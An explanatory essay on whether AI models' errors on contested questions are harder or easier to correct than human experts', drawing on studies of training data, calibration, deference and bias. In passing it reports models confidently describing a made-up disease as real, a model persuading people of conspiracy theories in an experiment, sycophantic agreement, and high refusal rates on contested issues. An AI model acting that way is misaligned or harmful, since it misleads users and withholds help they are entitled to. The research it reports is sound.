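# How AI Errors on Contested Questions Differ from the Errors of Human Experts

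## What it takes to correct an error on a contested question

Experts and AI models are both sometimes wrong about the questions people bring to them. A mistaken doctor or economist works among colleagues, critics and successors, any of whom may find the mistake and get it corrected, though usually slowly. A large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learns to write from enormous quantities of text) has no career to protect, and the company that built it has to make most of the changes needed to correct it. People disagree about whether these differences make a model's errors harder or easier to correct than an expert's.

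Disagreement hardly matters for plain factual errors. If an AI or a human expert gives the wrong boiling point for ethanol, anyone with a reference table can show it. Disagreement becomes a problem on questions that have no such table.

### Questions without an answer key

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree and which no accepted check currently settles. The shape of the Earth is not contested in this sense, even though some people think it is flat, because accepted checks settled it long ago. A puzzle that nobody has solved and nobody argues about is open rather than contested. A contested question can stop being contested if a good enough trial settles it.

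Some contested questions are empirical and some are moral. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, calls for several perspectives wherever there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". A decisive trial may one day settle an empirical dispute. It's less clear what would settle a moral dispute, or whether "error" is always the right word there.

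In a 2022 forecasting tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong record of prediction) how likely various threats were to destroy humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI in the long run. Both groups had four months to argue and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views. At least one group's probabilities must have been wrong, but nobody can yet say which group was further off.

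Errors on contested questions show up mostly in hindsight. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) looked for "medical reversals", meaning practices that a randomized trial found to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. They found 396, which is 13% of the 3,017 trials they examined and about a quarter of the trials that tested an established practice rather than a new one. These figures can't be read as an error rate for medicine, since researchers presumably prefer to test practices they already doubt. Before a trial, an error can look like ordinary practice, as it did with hormone therapy after menopause. Doctors began prescribing the therapy in the 1940s to delay the ills of ageing. When studies in the 1970s linked oestrogen on its own to cancer of the womb lining, doctors added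 progesterone to offset the risk, and by the 1990s hormone therapies were the most commonly prescribed medications. Investigators in the Women's Health Initiative, a set of large randomized trials, then concluded that the therapy was not suitable for preventing chronic disease, but even a careful doctor could not have looked that up in 1995.

Even in hindsight, the evidence can be incomplete. When Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked their 396 reversals against systematic reviews, the reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109. They found no review for the other 78.

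### What researchers use instead

Researchers can't grade answers to a question that is still in dispute, so they study questions whose answers they already have and hope the results also apply to disputed ones. How far the results apply depends on where the known answers came from.

Researchers often use retracted papers to test whether corrections reach AI models. A retraction is a journal's public notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles, and in more than 80% of cases the models answered that the article had not been retracted. The models had no web access, so the result reflects only what they retained from training. A test like this can show whether a published correction reaches a model, but not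 what happens when no correction exists, which is the normal condition of a contested question. A retraction also isn't a ruling on the underlying claim. One notice that Thelwall quotes, on a paper about near-ambient superconductivity, concerns the paper's account of its materials and measurements, not whether such a superconductor is possible.

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed automatic checkers for models' answers to 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Without the answers, they couldn't tell how well the checkers worked, so they tested them on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with known answers. There, as models improved, their skill at judging answers rose faster than their skill at producing them. This gives some reason to hope that models will help find errors, including their own.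 But Nie and colleagues kept only questions whose true answer an AI judge had rated objective and verifiable. Many contested questions would fail that filter, because the two sides disagree about what would count as verifying the answer.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a model argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. They treat such theories as a "proxy" for claims that deserve little credence, though they grant that not all of them are false. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the study false and 2% true. The design is well suited to studying how people pick up false beliefs from a model and whether a later correction removes them. It is much less suited to studying live disputes, because whoever corrects a conspiracy theory already knows the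 truth and usually has plenty of evidence.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with a model could reduce such beliefs when little evidence was available. The experiment ran within days of the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Compared with conversations about older theories, the share of the model's sentences that used facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower, and the share that stressed how much was still unknown was 7.2 points higher. Belief still fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had discussed something irrelevant. This is about as close to a live dispute as the method gets, but the experimenters still had to decide in advance which way belief should move,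 which nobody is in a position to do on a contested question.

Resolved forecasts come closest to providing an answer key for contested questions, because nobody knew the answers when the forecasters gave theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 short-range questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts did equally well overall. But they had disagreed most about the long run, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* still lists the link between short-run and medium-run accuracy as an open question, so the tie does little to settle their dispute.

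### How a model comes to have a position

A model's stated position on a question is the answer it tends to give across many wordings and conversations. Four things produce it, each building on the one before.

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text over a vast collection of documents, and whatever lean the documents have tends to turn up in the model's answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the stances in several open training sets with those of the models trained on them, across eight policy issues such as migration and welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88. Each correlation rests on only eight issues, so the margins of error are wide (0.46 to 0.98 for one model). A correlation also can't prove that changing the documents would change the model, though the documents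 very likely have some influence.

Developers then post-train the model, using further examples and ratings to shape how it answers. In the one model family that Ceron and colleagues could follow through every stage, post-training changed the strength of the political stances but not their direction. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) found a bigger change with a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe and alive. A Llama model trained only to predict text scored within the human range on all three, and its post-trained version scored well below that range. Each result rests on one family of models, and models without post-training follow instructions badly, which makes their answers noisy. Post-training also reflects company policy. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write synthetic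 training data. Under the constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on political questions and not volunteer political opinions, so on many contested questions its stated position will be a survey of views. Such a survey can still be wrong if it presents a settled matter as open.

The third is the system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer, or from a business building on the model, that the model receives before the user's message. A business can use it to switch off Claude's balanced default, for instance to run a debate-practice app. Small changes of wording can matter. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models a survey covering 119 possible positions on human nature, truth, authority and similar topics, and a contemplative system prompt of 171 words shifted more than half of those positions.

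The last option is retrieval, in which the model looks up documents, usually on the web, while composing its answer. The retrieved text becomes part of the prompt, and text in the prompt can greatly change how a model responds. In *MillStone* (2025), a test of how models respond to arguments on controversial issues, Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a side when the prompt contained no arguments, doing so more than 30% of the time on 19 issues. When the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones, the refusals disappeared. Search results may well have a similar effect.

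### A tendency, not an entry in a file

With this many layers there's no single answer to read off, and researchers have to estimate a position by asking over and over. Ceron and colleagues took 239 policy statements, put each one in 72 different ways and sampled 30 replies to each version, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. The stance of model *m* on policy *p* is then an average over the relevant statements *j*:

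Stance(*p*, *m*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *a*(*p*, *j*) × *r*(*m*, *j*)

Here *n* is the number of statements the model answered that bear on the policy, *a* is +1 if agreeing with the statement supports the policy and −1 if it opposes it, and *r* is the model's response, from −1 for disagreement to +1 for agreement. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on a statement in favour of free childcare and −0.6 on one against it. Its stance on childcare is (0.8 + 0.6)/2, or 0.7. A score near zero means the model's answers don't consistently favour either side.

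These tendencies can change with the way a model is asked. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) put 24 political issues to nine models, first directly and then by four other methods. At least one of the other methods changed the stance in 98 of the 216 combinations of issue and model. Sometimes a change of language reversed the answer, plausibly because, for example, Turkish documents more often take the Turkish side in the dispute over the Aegean islands and Greek documents the Greek side. Some apparent shifts are not real changes of stance. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) traces some disagreement between methods to labelling problems, poor replies, or replies that take a stance on slightly different things.

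The wording of a question also affects how visible a model's position is. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) found that asking models to describe the range of existing opinions suppressed their own stance as thoroughly as asking what experts agree on. When the wording was neutral, most models stated positions without marking them with "I think."

Attempts to delete a claim from a model also suggest that the claim is not stored in one place. If it were, deleting it under one wording should delete it under all of them. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, used one set of questions to train small models to forget claims from retracted papers, then tested the models on differently worded questions about the same claims. In one typical run, exact answers fell from 88% to 45% on the questions used for the forgetting, but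 only from 85% to 78% on the others. A harsher method removed the claims under both sets of questions in one model, but that model's score on a general knowledge test dropped from 65% to 51%. Larger models may behave differently.

This is why the word "belief" needs to be used carefully. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use it only in a functional sense, in which a model believes something insofar as treating it as a believer helps predict what it does. People's answers also shift with the wording, but someone who wants an expert to reconsider can argue with the expert, who will remember the argument.

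### Detection, revision, repair

Correcting an error takes three steps. Someone finds it (detection), the source changes its answer (revision), and the people who took in the error learn of the change (repair). Any step can fail while the others succeed.

As an invented example, suppose neurologists disagree about whether sleeping with the head raised prevents migraines, and one of them has recommended it for fifteen years, in her clinic and in a textbook chapter. Then a trial with 4,000 patients finds no benefit. The error has now been detected, though she may object, perhaps rightly, that the trial used the wrong pillows. Revision comes when she stops giving the advice and rewrites the chapter. Repair is slower because it means reaching people who already have the old advice. She can tell patients at their next appointment, but some have moved away, some have passed the tip on to a sister,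 and the old edition of the textbook is still on the shelf.

Four mechanisms move human experts through these steps. In peer review, other specialists examine a piece of work and can demand changes or reject it. Rival schools look for each other's mistakes, which helps to the extent that they don't make the same ones. Experts risk their reputations if they are wrong in public, which gives them a reason to take care. Through generational turnover, younger experts who learned something different replace those who won't change their minds.

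Now suppose a model gives the same advice. The trial is equally good evidence, but someone also has to notice what the model is telling people. A user who asks for migraine tips is told to raise their pillow, while a researcher who asks whether neurologists agree about raised pillows gets a fair summary of the debate and finds nothing wrong. If web search is on, the model may find the trial and drop the advice in that conversation, but otherwise it may keep answering from older text. The developer can retrain the model, or an app's operator can add a line to the system prompt, but either change may miss some wordings of the question or some products. A change that works reaches everyone who asks from then on, which no neurologist can do. But someone who got the advice earlier and has slept badly since won't learn of the correction unless someone contacts them or they ask again.

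Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by screens. In early 2024 they posted two blog entries and two mock papers about it, at least one of which stated that it was made up. By that April, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were all describing the condition as real, and some scientists cited the papers. The team didn't have to detect the error, because they knew from the start that the disease was fake, and no informed person ever argued that it was real. The preprint server has since removed both papers, but that did not by itself change any model's answer or reach anyone who had already blamed their sore eyes on bixonimania.

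## The case that AI errors are harder to dislodge

Even if every chatbot stopped describing bixonimania tomorrow, some people would go on believing they had it. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist, and Abeba Birhane, who studies bias in AI systems, focused on this problem in *How AI can distort human beliefs*, a short article published in *Science* in 2023. Some developers had suggested that people must use the models so that developers could find and fix problems. Kidd and Birhane objected that fixing a model does little for the people it has already misled.

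They ran no new experiments. Their argument applies older findings from psychology to AI, and it has five main premises:

1. People form stronger, longer-lasting beliefs when a source seems confident and knowledgeable. Even young children learn better from someone who claims to know the subject.
2. Models give few signs of doubt. People say "I think", pause, stumble and correct themselves, while a model produces fluent text whether it is right or wrong.
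3. People ask a model when they are uncertain, which is when they are most open to learning. Any answer, even a false one, settles the uncertainty, and they don't weigh later evidence in the same way.
4. Repetition deepens belief, even in statements that contradict what someone already knows. As companies build models into search engines and phones, people will meet the same errors more often.
5. One system passes the same error to many people, who can then pass it on to each other.

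Kidd and Birhane conclude that false information from a model will be "difficult to update after the fact", and that a faulty belief can pass from person to person "in perpetuity". Withdrawing the system may not remove the belief. Judges who have worked with risk scores biased against Black defendants, for example, may keep the bias after the court stops using the scores.

Kidd and Birhane reject the human error rate as a baseline for judging AI errors, because people usually signal their doubts and models don't. Suppose an accountant and a chatbot each answer 100 tax questions and get ten wrong. The accountant says "I'd have to check that" before eight of the wrong answers, so the client believes only the other two. The chatbot sounds equally sure of every answer, so the client believes all ten errors.

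This reasoning holds only if the accountant's doubts are mostly about the wrong answers. The error rate also matters. A chatbot that got one question in 100 wrong would leave the client with fewer false beliefs than the accountant did, however sure it sounded.

### Letting the authority decide

Kidd and Birhane describe how people react to a source that seems to know a lot. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers the philosophical question of how people should react when the source is an AI system that outperforms human experts. Lange calls such a system an artificial epistemic authority, meaning roughly that it is much better placed than the user to find the truth in some field and can help the user do so.

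One answer is preemption, which means replacing your own reasons with the authority's verdict instead of weighing the two together. If you think a new soap caused your rash and a doctor diagnoses ringworm, then under preemption you no longer treat the soap as evidence about the cause.

The main argument for preemption is based on the authority's track record. If an AI is right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions, you are right on 70%, and your mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes, then you would disagree on about 34 questions out of 100, and the AI would be right on 27 of those. If you overruled it on a random half of the disagreements, your accuracy would be 80%, compared with 90% if you copied all its answers. Overruling it would improve your accuracy only if you could pick out the seven disagreements in which it is wrong.

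People have ways to recognize when a human expert is wrong. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, gives the example of a doctor who has always given sensible advice but one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. Jäger also reports the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's proposal that laypeople can reject an authority's claim if other authorities disagree, if the reasoning contains a logical mistake, or if the claim implies something false about another subject.

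Philosophers had already raised several objections to preemption, and Lange thinks that three of them grow stronger when the authority is an AI:

- **Apparent infallibility.** Any authority can overlook something you know. An AI with an impressive record and hidden reasoning may give the impression that it has already considered everything, so users drop their own reasons more readily than they would with a human expert.
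- **Entrenchment.** People who grow up trusting bad authorities find it hard to escape them. AI systems can also shape what people see in the first place, and Lange argues that they lack the "failure markers" that give a failing expert away, such as hesitation, self-doubt and reasoning that others can inspect.
- **Loss of one's own grounds.** A doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an expert's can usually reconstruct some of the expert's. If she abandons it for a bare verdict from a machine, she has no reasons left.

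The worry about lost grounds applies more to a program that labels X-rays than to a chatbot, which can keep giving reasons, though those reasons may not be why it gave its answer. Grundmann's three checks also work on a chatbot's text, since a user can ask a doctor or look for contradictions. So it's too strong to say that a chatbot's failures can't be detected, though spotting them may take more work than noticing that a person has stopped answering.

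Noticing an AI's error may also take more knowledge than the user has. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that language models' fluency gives a strong impression of professional authority. In one test, they asked several models to write up a supposed finding for a physics journal, and only one or two noticed that it required a neutron star heavier than physics allows. A layperson reading the resulting paper would be unlikely to notice the problem.

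Lange instead proposes treating the AI's output as one reason among others, though often a weighty one. Users should defer by default to a system that has proved reliable, but withhold or revisit their deference in four cases: when the question lies outside the field where the system was shown to be reliable, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, and when the user knows something that the system plausibly didn't consider. Lange adds that experts who defer too readily may lose the skill to check the AI at all, which would also make its errors harder to detect.

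This is closer to preemption than it first sounds, since Hexsel defends a narrower preemption thesis, on which people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. The main practical difference is that Lange wants people to keep considering their own reasons, which would also let them notice when one of the four exceptions applies.

On contested questions, one of the exceptions nearly always applies, because a comparably reliable authority usually disagrees. The track-record argument is also weak here, because nobody can score a model's past answers to questions that are still in dispute. A good record on settled questions in the same field may be some evidence of reliability, but it doesn't justify disregarding one's own reasons.

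Few current AI systems qualify as authorities by Lange's standard, though some medical-imaging systems come close. People may still defer to systems that don't qualify. In a later article on chatbots in therapy, Lange (2026) leaves open whether people can keep their deference moderate over long use, given how readily they treat a chatbot as a person.

### Safeguards for human mistakes

Institutions also depend on knowing how experts fail. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that societies have long built safeguards against the mistakes people tend to make. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless when they do one task for too long. Surgical teams count their instruments, and appeals courts review lower courts' decisions.

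Many of these safeguards work because human mistakes follow a pattern. They cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge and get worse when the person is tired, and someone who makes mistakes in calculus will often answer "I don't know" to other calculus questions. Schneier and Sanders argue that a language model's mistakes are scattered much more evenly and made with full confidence. A model might be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. If they are right, a model's errors are harder to detect. An auditor who catches a bookkeeper in one error knows which other entries to recheck, but finding one error from a model would be little help in finding the next.

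Some evidence suggests that the scatter is less random than this, at least where people themselves disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how models and people labelled the same texts. On texts that divided the people, the models agreed with them much less often and also disagreed more with each other. Disagreement isn't necessarily error, and labelling texts is a narrow task. Still, contested questions divide people by definition, so a model's trouble with them may be more like people's than the cabbages suggest. If so, old safeguards such as a second opinion should still be useful.

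Schneier and Sanders also propose asking the model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, a safeguard that people would never tolerate if questioned this way. This should catch errors that depend on the wording. But if the model has learned an error from a bias in its training documents, it will keep giving the same wrong answer, and the user may take the agreement for confirmation.

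### Models now express more doubt

Kidd and Birhane, Lange, and Schneier and Sanders all rely on the premise that models show no doubt when they are wrong. This premise is the most dated part of their arguments.

In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge on which all but three models were more likely to make something up than to answer correctly. A year later, scores on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are very different. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none. The lowest rate is now 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. At that rate, a model that failed on 50 questions would have given a wrong answer to about two of them and a partial answer or none to the other 48.

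Declining to answer is a different skill from knowing the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, at 79%, while a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest hallucination rate. New releases don't always improve on old ones. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

Models also express uncertainty in ordinary conversations. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges that users had shared or donated, most of them with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity. They found wording that expressed uncertainty in 62% of Grok's answers. So it is no longer true that models as a group never express uncertainty.

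The accountant's doubts were useful because they were about the answers that were wrong, and it's much less clear that a model's are. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy. (A well-calibrated source is right on about 70% of the answers it is 70% sure of.) On multiple-choice questions in seven languages, the probability that the model assigned internally to each possible answer was the best measure of confidence, followed by the hedges in its wording and then by the percentages it gave when asked how confident it was. It would be more accurate now to say that models represent uncertainty but communicate it badly than to say, as Kidd and Birhane did, that they have no representation of it at all.

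Badly placed hedges have drawbacks. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people less likely to accept an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. More detailed displays of doubt can even backfire. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often, while marking it for the whole answer made them less sure of their own final decisions.

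Users who don't know that a question is contested may get no warning that it is. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* found that most models leave out "I think" when a question is worded neutrally, which is how these users are likely to word it.

Confidence has a less simple effect than Kidd and Birhane's premise suggests. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI's response, and rate them again. Some responses hedged, some used words such as "undoubtedly", and some did neither. Detailed responses in this last, plain tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also moved people towards the AI's view, but led fewer of them to switch sides.

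The plain tone was also the model's default. This supports a weaker version of the premise, in which a model persuades people without boasting, as long as it doesn't hedge. But the second rating came right after the response, so the experiment can't show whether confident sources produce longer-lasting beliefs.

### Does an answer close the question?

Kidd and Birhane's claim about timing makes AI errors look especially hard to correct. If people consult a model just when their minds are open, and close them once they have an answer, a correction that arrives a week later comes too late to change their minds.

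People don't always come to a chatbot with open minds, though. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews evidence that people tend to look for cases that fit what they already suspect. In a classic experiment, psychologist Peter Wason asked people to work out a hidden rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Those who suspected "increasing even numbers" would typically try 8-10-12, which fits their guess, rather than something that might refute it. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot why screens cause eye disease already mostly believes that they do. If the chatbot agrees, it strengthens that belief, but the person wasn't undecided when they asked.

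Biswas and Lin found that when users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from an AI, they questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. The rate varied widely, reaching at least 70% in the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations. In the other 71.3% of replies, users carried on without questioning the answer, although some may have checked it elsewhere. And a user who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the same model that may have made the mistake.

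Wu and colleagues' experiment also counts against a strong version of the claim. Participants had to take a side before they saw the AI's response, and in 21% of trials they then switched to the AI's side. This shows that taking a position doesn't by itself stop people from changing it minutes later, but it doesn't test settled beliefs, since many participants may not have cared much about their first answer.

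### Repetition

The premise about repetition has the best evidence. People rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) describes the effect in people aged 5 to 80 and for material including trivia, rumours and advertising claims. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and the statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite work that found the effect still present after a month.

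But the effect seems to appear whatever the source, so it isn't special to AI. The same should happen with a false claim in a newspaper column that friends repeat. AI makes this worse only if it causes people to encounter the same false claim more often, which depends on how widely companies build models into other products and whether the models share their errors. The effect may also weaken with longer delays. According to *The Trajectory of Truth*, a study that tracked the effect over time, the leading explanations predict this because the feeling of familiarity fades.

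### From "difficult" to "in perpetuity"

Kidd and Birhane's premises support "difficult to update" fairly well, but "in perpetuity" is a much stronger claim, because a belief can be hard to correct without being permanent. Many conspiracy beliefs are hard to correct, yet Costello and Pennycook (2026) report in *Just the Facts* that conversations with an AI reduce them substantially, apparently because the AI supplies relevant counterevidence.

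How long a belief lasts in a population depends on how many people each believer convinces, as well as on how long each believer holds it. Suppose that each person who holds a false belief convinces, on average, 0.8 others before giving it up or dying. After ten rounds, a million believers would dwindle to about 107,000, even if no one ever came across a correction. If each convinces one or more others on average, the error can last indefinitely, even if every individual eventually drops it. Stubborn believers make this more likely because they have longer to convince others, but the belief can still die out if they convince too few.

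If a model keeps repeating the error and adds 100,000 new believers each round, and each believer still convinces only 0.8 others, the total levels off at about 500,000 and stays there for as long as the model gives the same answer. Kidd and Birhane describe one way the error could outlast any single model, which is that the model's output ends up on the web and developers train the next model on it. So an error could persist even if no believer is especially stubborn, provided successive models keep making it. If developers correct it, the number of believers starts to fall, at a rate that depends on how hard those beliefs are to change.

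## The case that AI errors are ordinary errors, or easier to fix

The view opposed to Kidd and Birhane's is that a model's errors are mostly ones that people make too, and that they are easier to find and fix in software. A developer can correct a model with roughly one update, which nobody can do for a whole profession. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan made a well-known version of this argument in the New York Times three years before ChatGPT appeared. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compared two studies of racial bias that he had helped to run.

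For the first, from 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with made-up résumés, randomly giving half of them distinctively black names. Résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks. The work took months, because the researchers had to collect advertisements every day, fax the résumés, set up phone numbers with voicemail and wait for calls.

The second study, from 2019, examined an algorithm that health systems used to identify their sickest patients. The algorithm had affected about 100 million people in the United States. It rated black patients as lower risk than equally sick white patients. The designers had measured sickness by health spending, and American society spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones. Removing the bias would more than double the number of black patients who got extra help.

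Detecting the algorithm's bias was much easier. The researchers could in effect test what it would do with a patient hundreds of thousands of times and compare the results by race. Fixing the bias was easier too. The résumé study showed bias on average but not which firms were at fault, and training against implicit bias has a modest effect at best. The researchers and the manufacturer both built prototypes that would fix the algorithm's problem, and many health systems accepted the researchers' offer of free help.

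Mullainathan didn't think this would happen by itself. He had argued earlier, with Kleinberg, Ludwig and Cass Sunstein, that algorithms make discrimination far easier to detect, given the right safeguards. In the 2019 essay, he wrote that these safeguards would require developers to store the data they used to build and test an algorithm, and a well-funded regulator with trained auditors to examine it. He wrote that the United States did not have such regulation.

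He also thought people were comparing algorithms with the wrong thing. In *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, published in Communications of the ACM, he said that a biased algorithm should make people worry even more about how humans currently decide. Kidd and Birhane reject the human error rate as a baseline because people signal their doubts. But a manager who passed over Jamal's résumé and called Brendan signaled no doubt to either applicant, and may not have known that the name made a difference.

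### From scoring patients to answering questions

Mullainathan's method of finding errors also works well on language models. Ceron and colleagues needed 2,160 answers to estimate a model's stance on a single policy statement, more than any economist would agree to give. Costello and colleagues used an automated fact-checker to grade 95,707 statements that models made in three of their experiments on conspiracy theories.

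They also tried a simple fix by adding an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the standard model argued for a conspiracy theory, the instruction cut the share of its checkable supporting claims that were false from 22.8% to 5.9%. The average rise in participants' belief in the theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6 on a 100-point scale, while the model remained about as good at arguing people out of conspiracy theories. An operator could add such a line to a system prompt and change the answers that every user of an app receives at once.

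The instruction didn't remove the whole effect, partly because a model can mislead people with true statements. It can pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. A fact-checker that grades one claim at a time won't catch this.

A model also has no career to protect. *Power to the laypeople!* (Page, 2026) gives the example of Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. In Raoult's first study, the researchers didn't assign treatment at random, and they left several treated patients with poor outcomes out of the final analysis. His second study had no control group. The journal later retracted the first paper, but in a television debate in June 2026, Raoult still answered criticism by saying that he was a doctor and a scientist. Page asked ChatGPT about the drug and got a clear answer in plain English. He argues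 that experts can exploit claims that are hard to check, and that AI makes checking easy.

Page ran the test six years late, though, long after researchers had found the problems, so the model was passing on a known correction to someone who had missed it. A model might have helped more in March 2020, since a careful reader can spot missing control groups and dropped patients, but Page's example doesn't test that. Page concedes that models have a political slant, so they may not check every side's experts equally well. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) hopes that models can check politicians' claims too, but also describes a bad scenario that resembles Orwell's *1984*.

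The philosopher Dan Williams makes a broader argument in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. He argues that social media moved influence away from experts and towards the beliefs and biases of the public, and that chatbots move it back towards experts. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes and discusses the passages that draw this contrast. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* credits Williams with the word "technocratising" for the effect of chatbots.

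If Williams is right, many of a model's errors on contested questions are ordinary expert errors, learned from what experts have written. They should become less common as experts correct themselves and developers train new models on their newer writing. Even with these errors, someone who would otherwise have asked a stranger on social media may be better off asking the model. But Williams's argument gives no reason to expect the model to be right where the experts are wrong.

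### When AI corrects the experts

In October 2026, AI systems showed that a widely held expert belief about 3-SAT, a puzzle in theoretical computer science, was false. Suppose you are planning a dinner and must satisfy conditions such as "Ana comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays away." Each condition names three people, and at least one part must be true. With *n* possible guests there are 2ⁿ guest lists, so 30 people give about a billion. The question is how much faster a computer can find a list that works, or establish that none exists, than by trying every list.

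Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, there is a constant *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case for *n* guests. If *c* were 0.1, ten extra guests would double the minimum time.

Computer scientists usually can't prove outright that a problem is hard, so they prove that it is hard if the hypothesis is true. For example, they showed that if the hypothesis is true, no method of finding *k* mutual friends among *n* people could do fundamentally better than trying every group of *k*. Many such results depended on the same unproved hypothesis.

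Experts knew that such assumptions might fail. The computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch write the blog Computational Complexity. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow discussed several of these assumptions, including a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and said that researchers couldn't be completely confident in them but were unlikely to disprove them soon. Gasarch drafted a note around 2024 and published it in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). In it he called the Exponential Time Hypothesis widely believed, and his two reasons for believing it were that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method and that it was his opinion.

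OpenAI announced on October 26 that its model had found an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core of the paper's algorithm on October 16, with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output.

The number of steps in OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly as 2 to the power *r* × *n*, where *r* is proportional to

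log log *n* / √(log *n*)

This fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so *r* eventually falls below whatever value of *c* the hypothesis's defenders choose. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a multiplying constant of 1, *r* is 0.5 when *n* is 2²⁵⁶ and still about 0.31 when *n* is 2¹⁰²⁴. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with this speed tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold an input that large, so the discovery changes what experts should believe but doesn't make any real problem easier to solve.

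In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow points out that the results that relied on the hypothesis may still be true. Finding *k* mutual friends may be exactly as hard as people thought, but the old argument no longer shows it. By November 1 Gasarch had proposed a weaker replacement for the hypothesis. Anthropic's AI had also refuted two of his other favourite assumptions that month, and he suggested new limits for those problems, though an AI might break those too.

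An AI may be able to correct experts partly because the experts have stopped looking for evidence against what they believe. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports a similar case, in which an OpenAI model overturned another conjecture. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that people's belief in the conjecture had probably limited their progress. It is risky for a young mathematician to spend a career trying to refute something everyone believes, but a company can have a model work on it for a few days.

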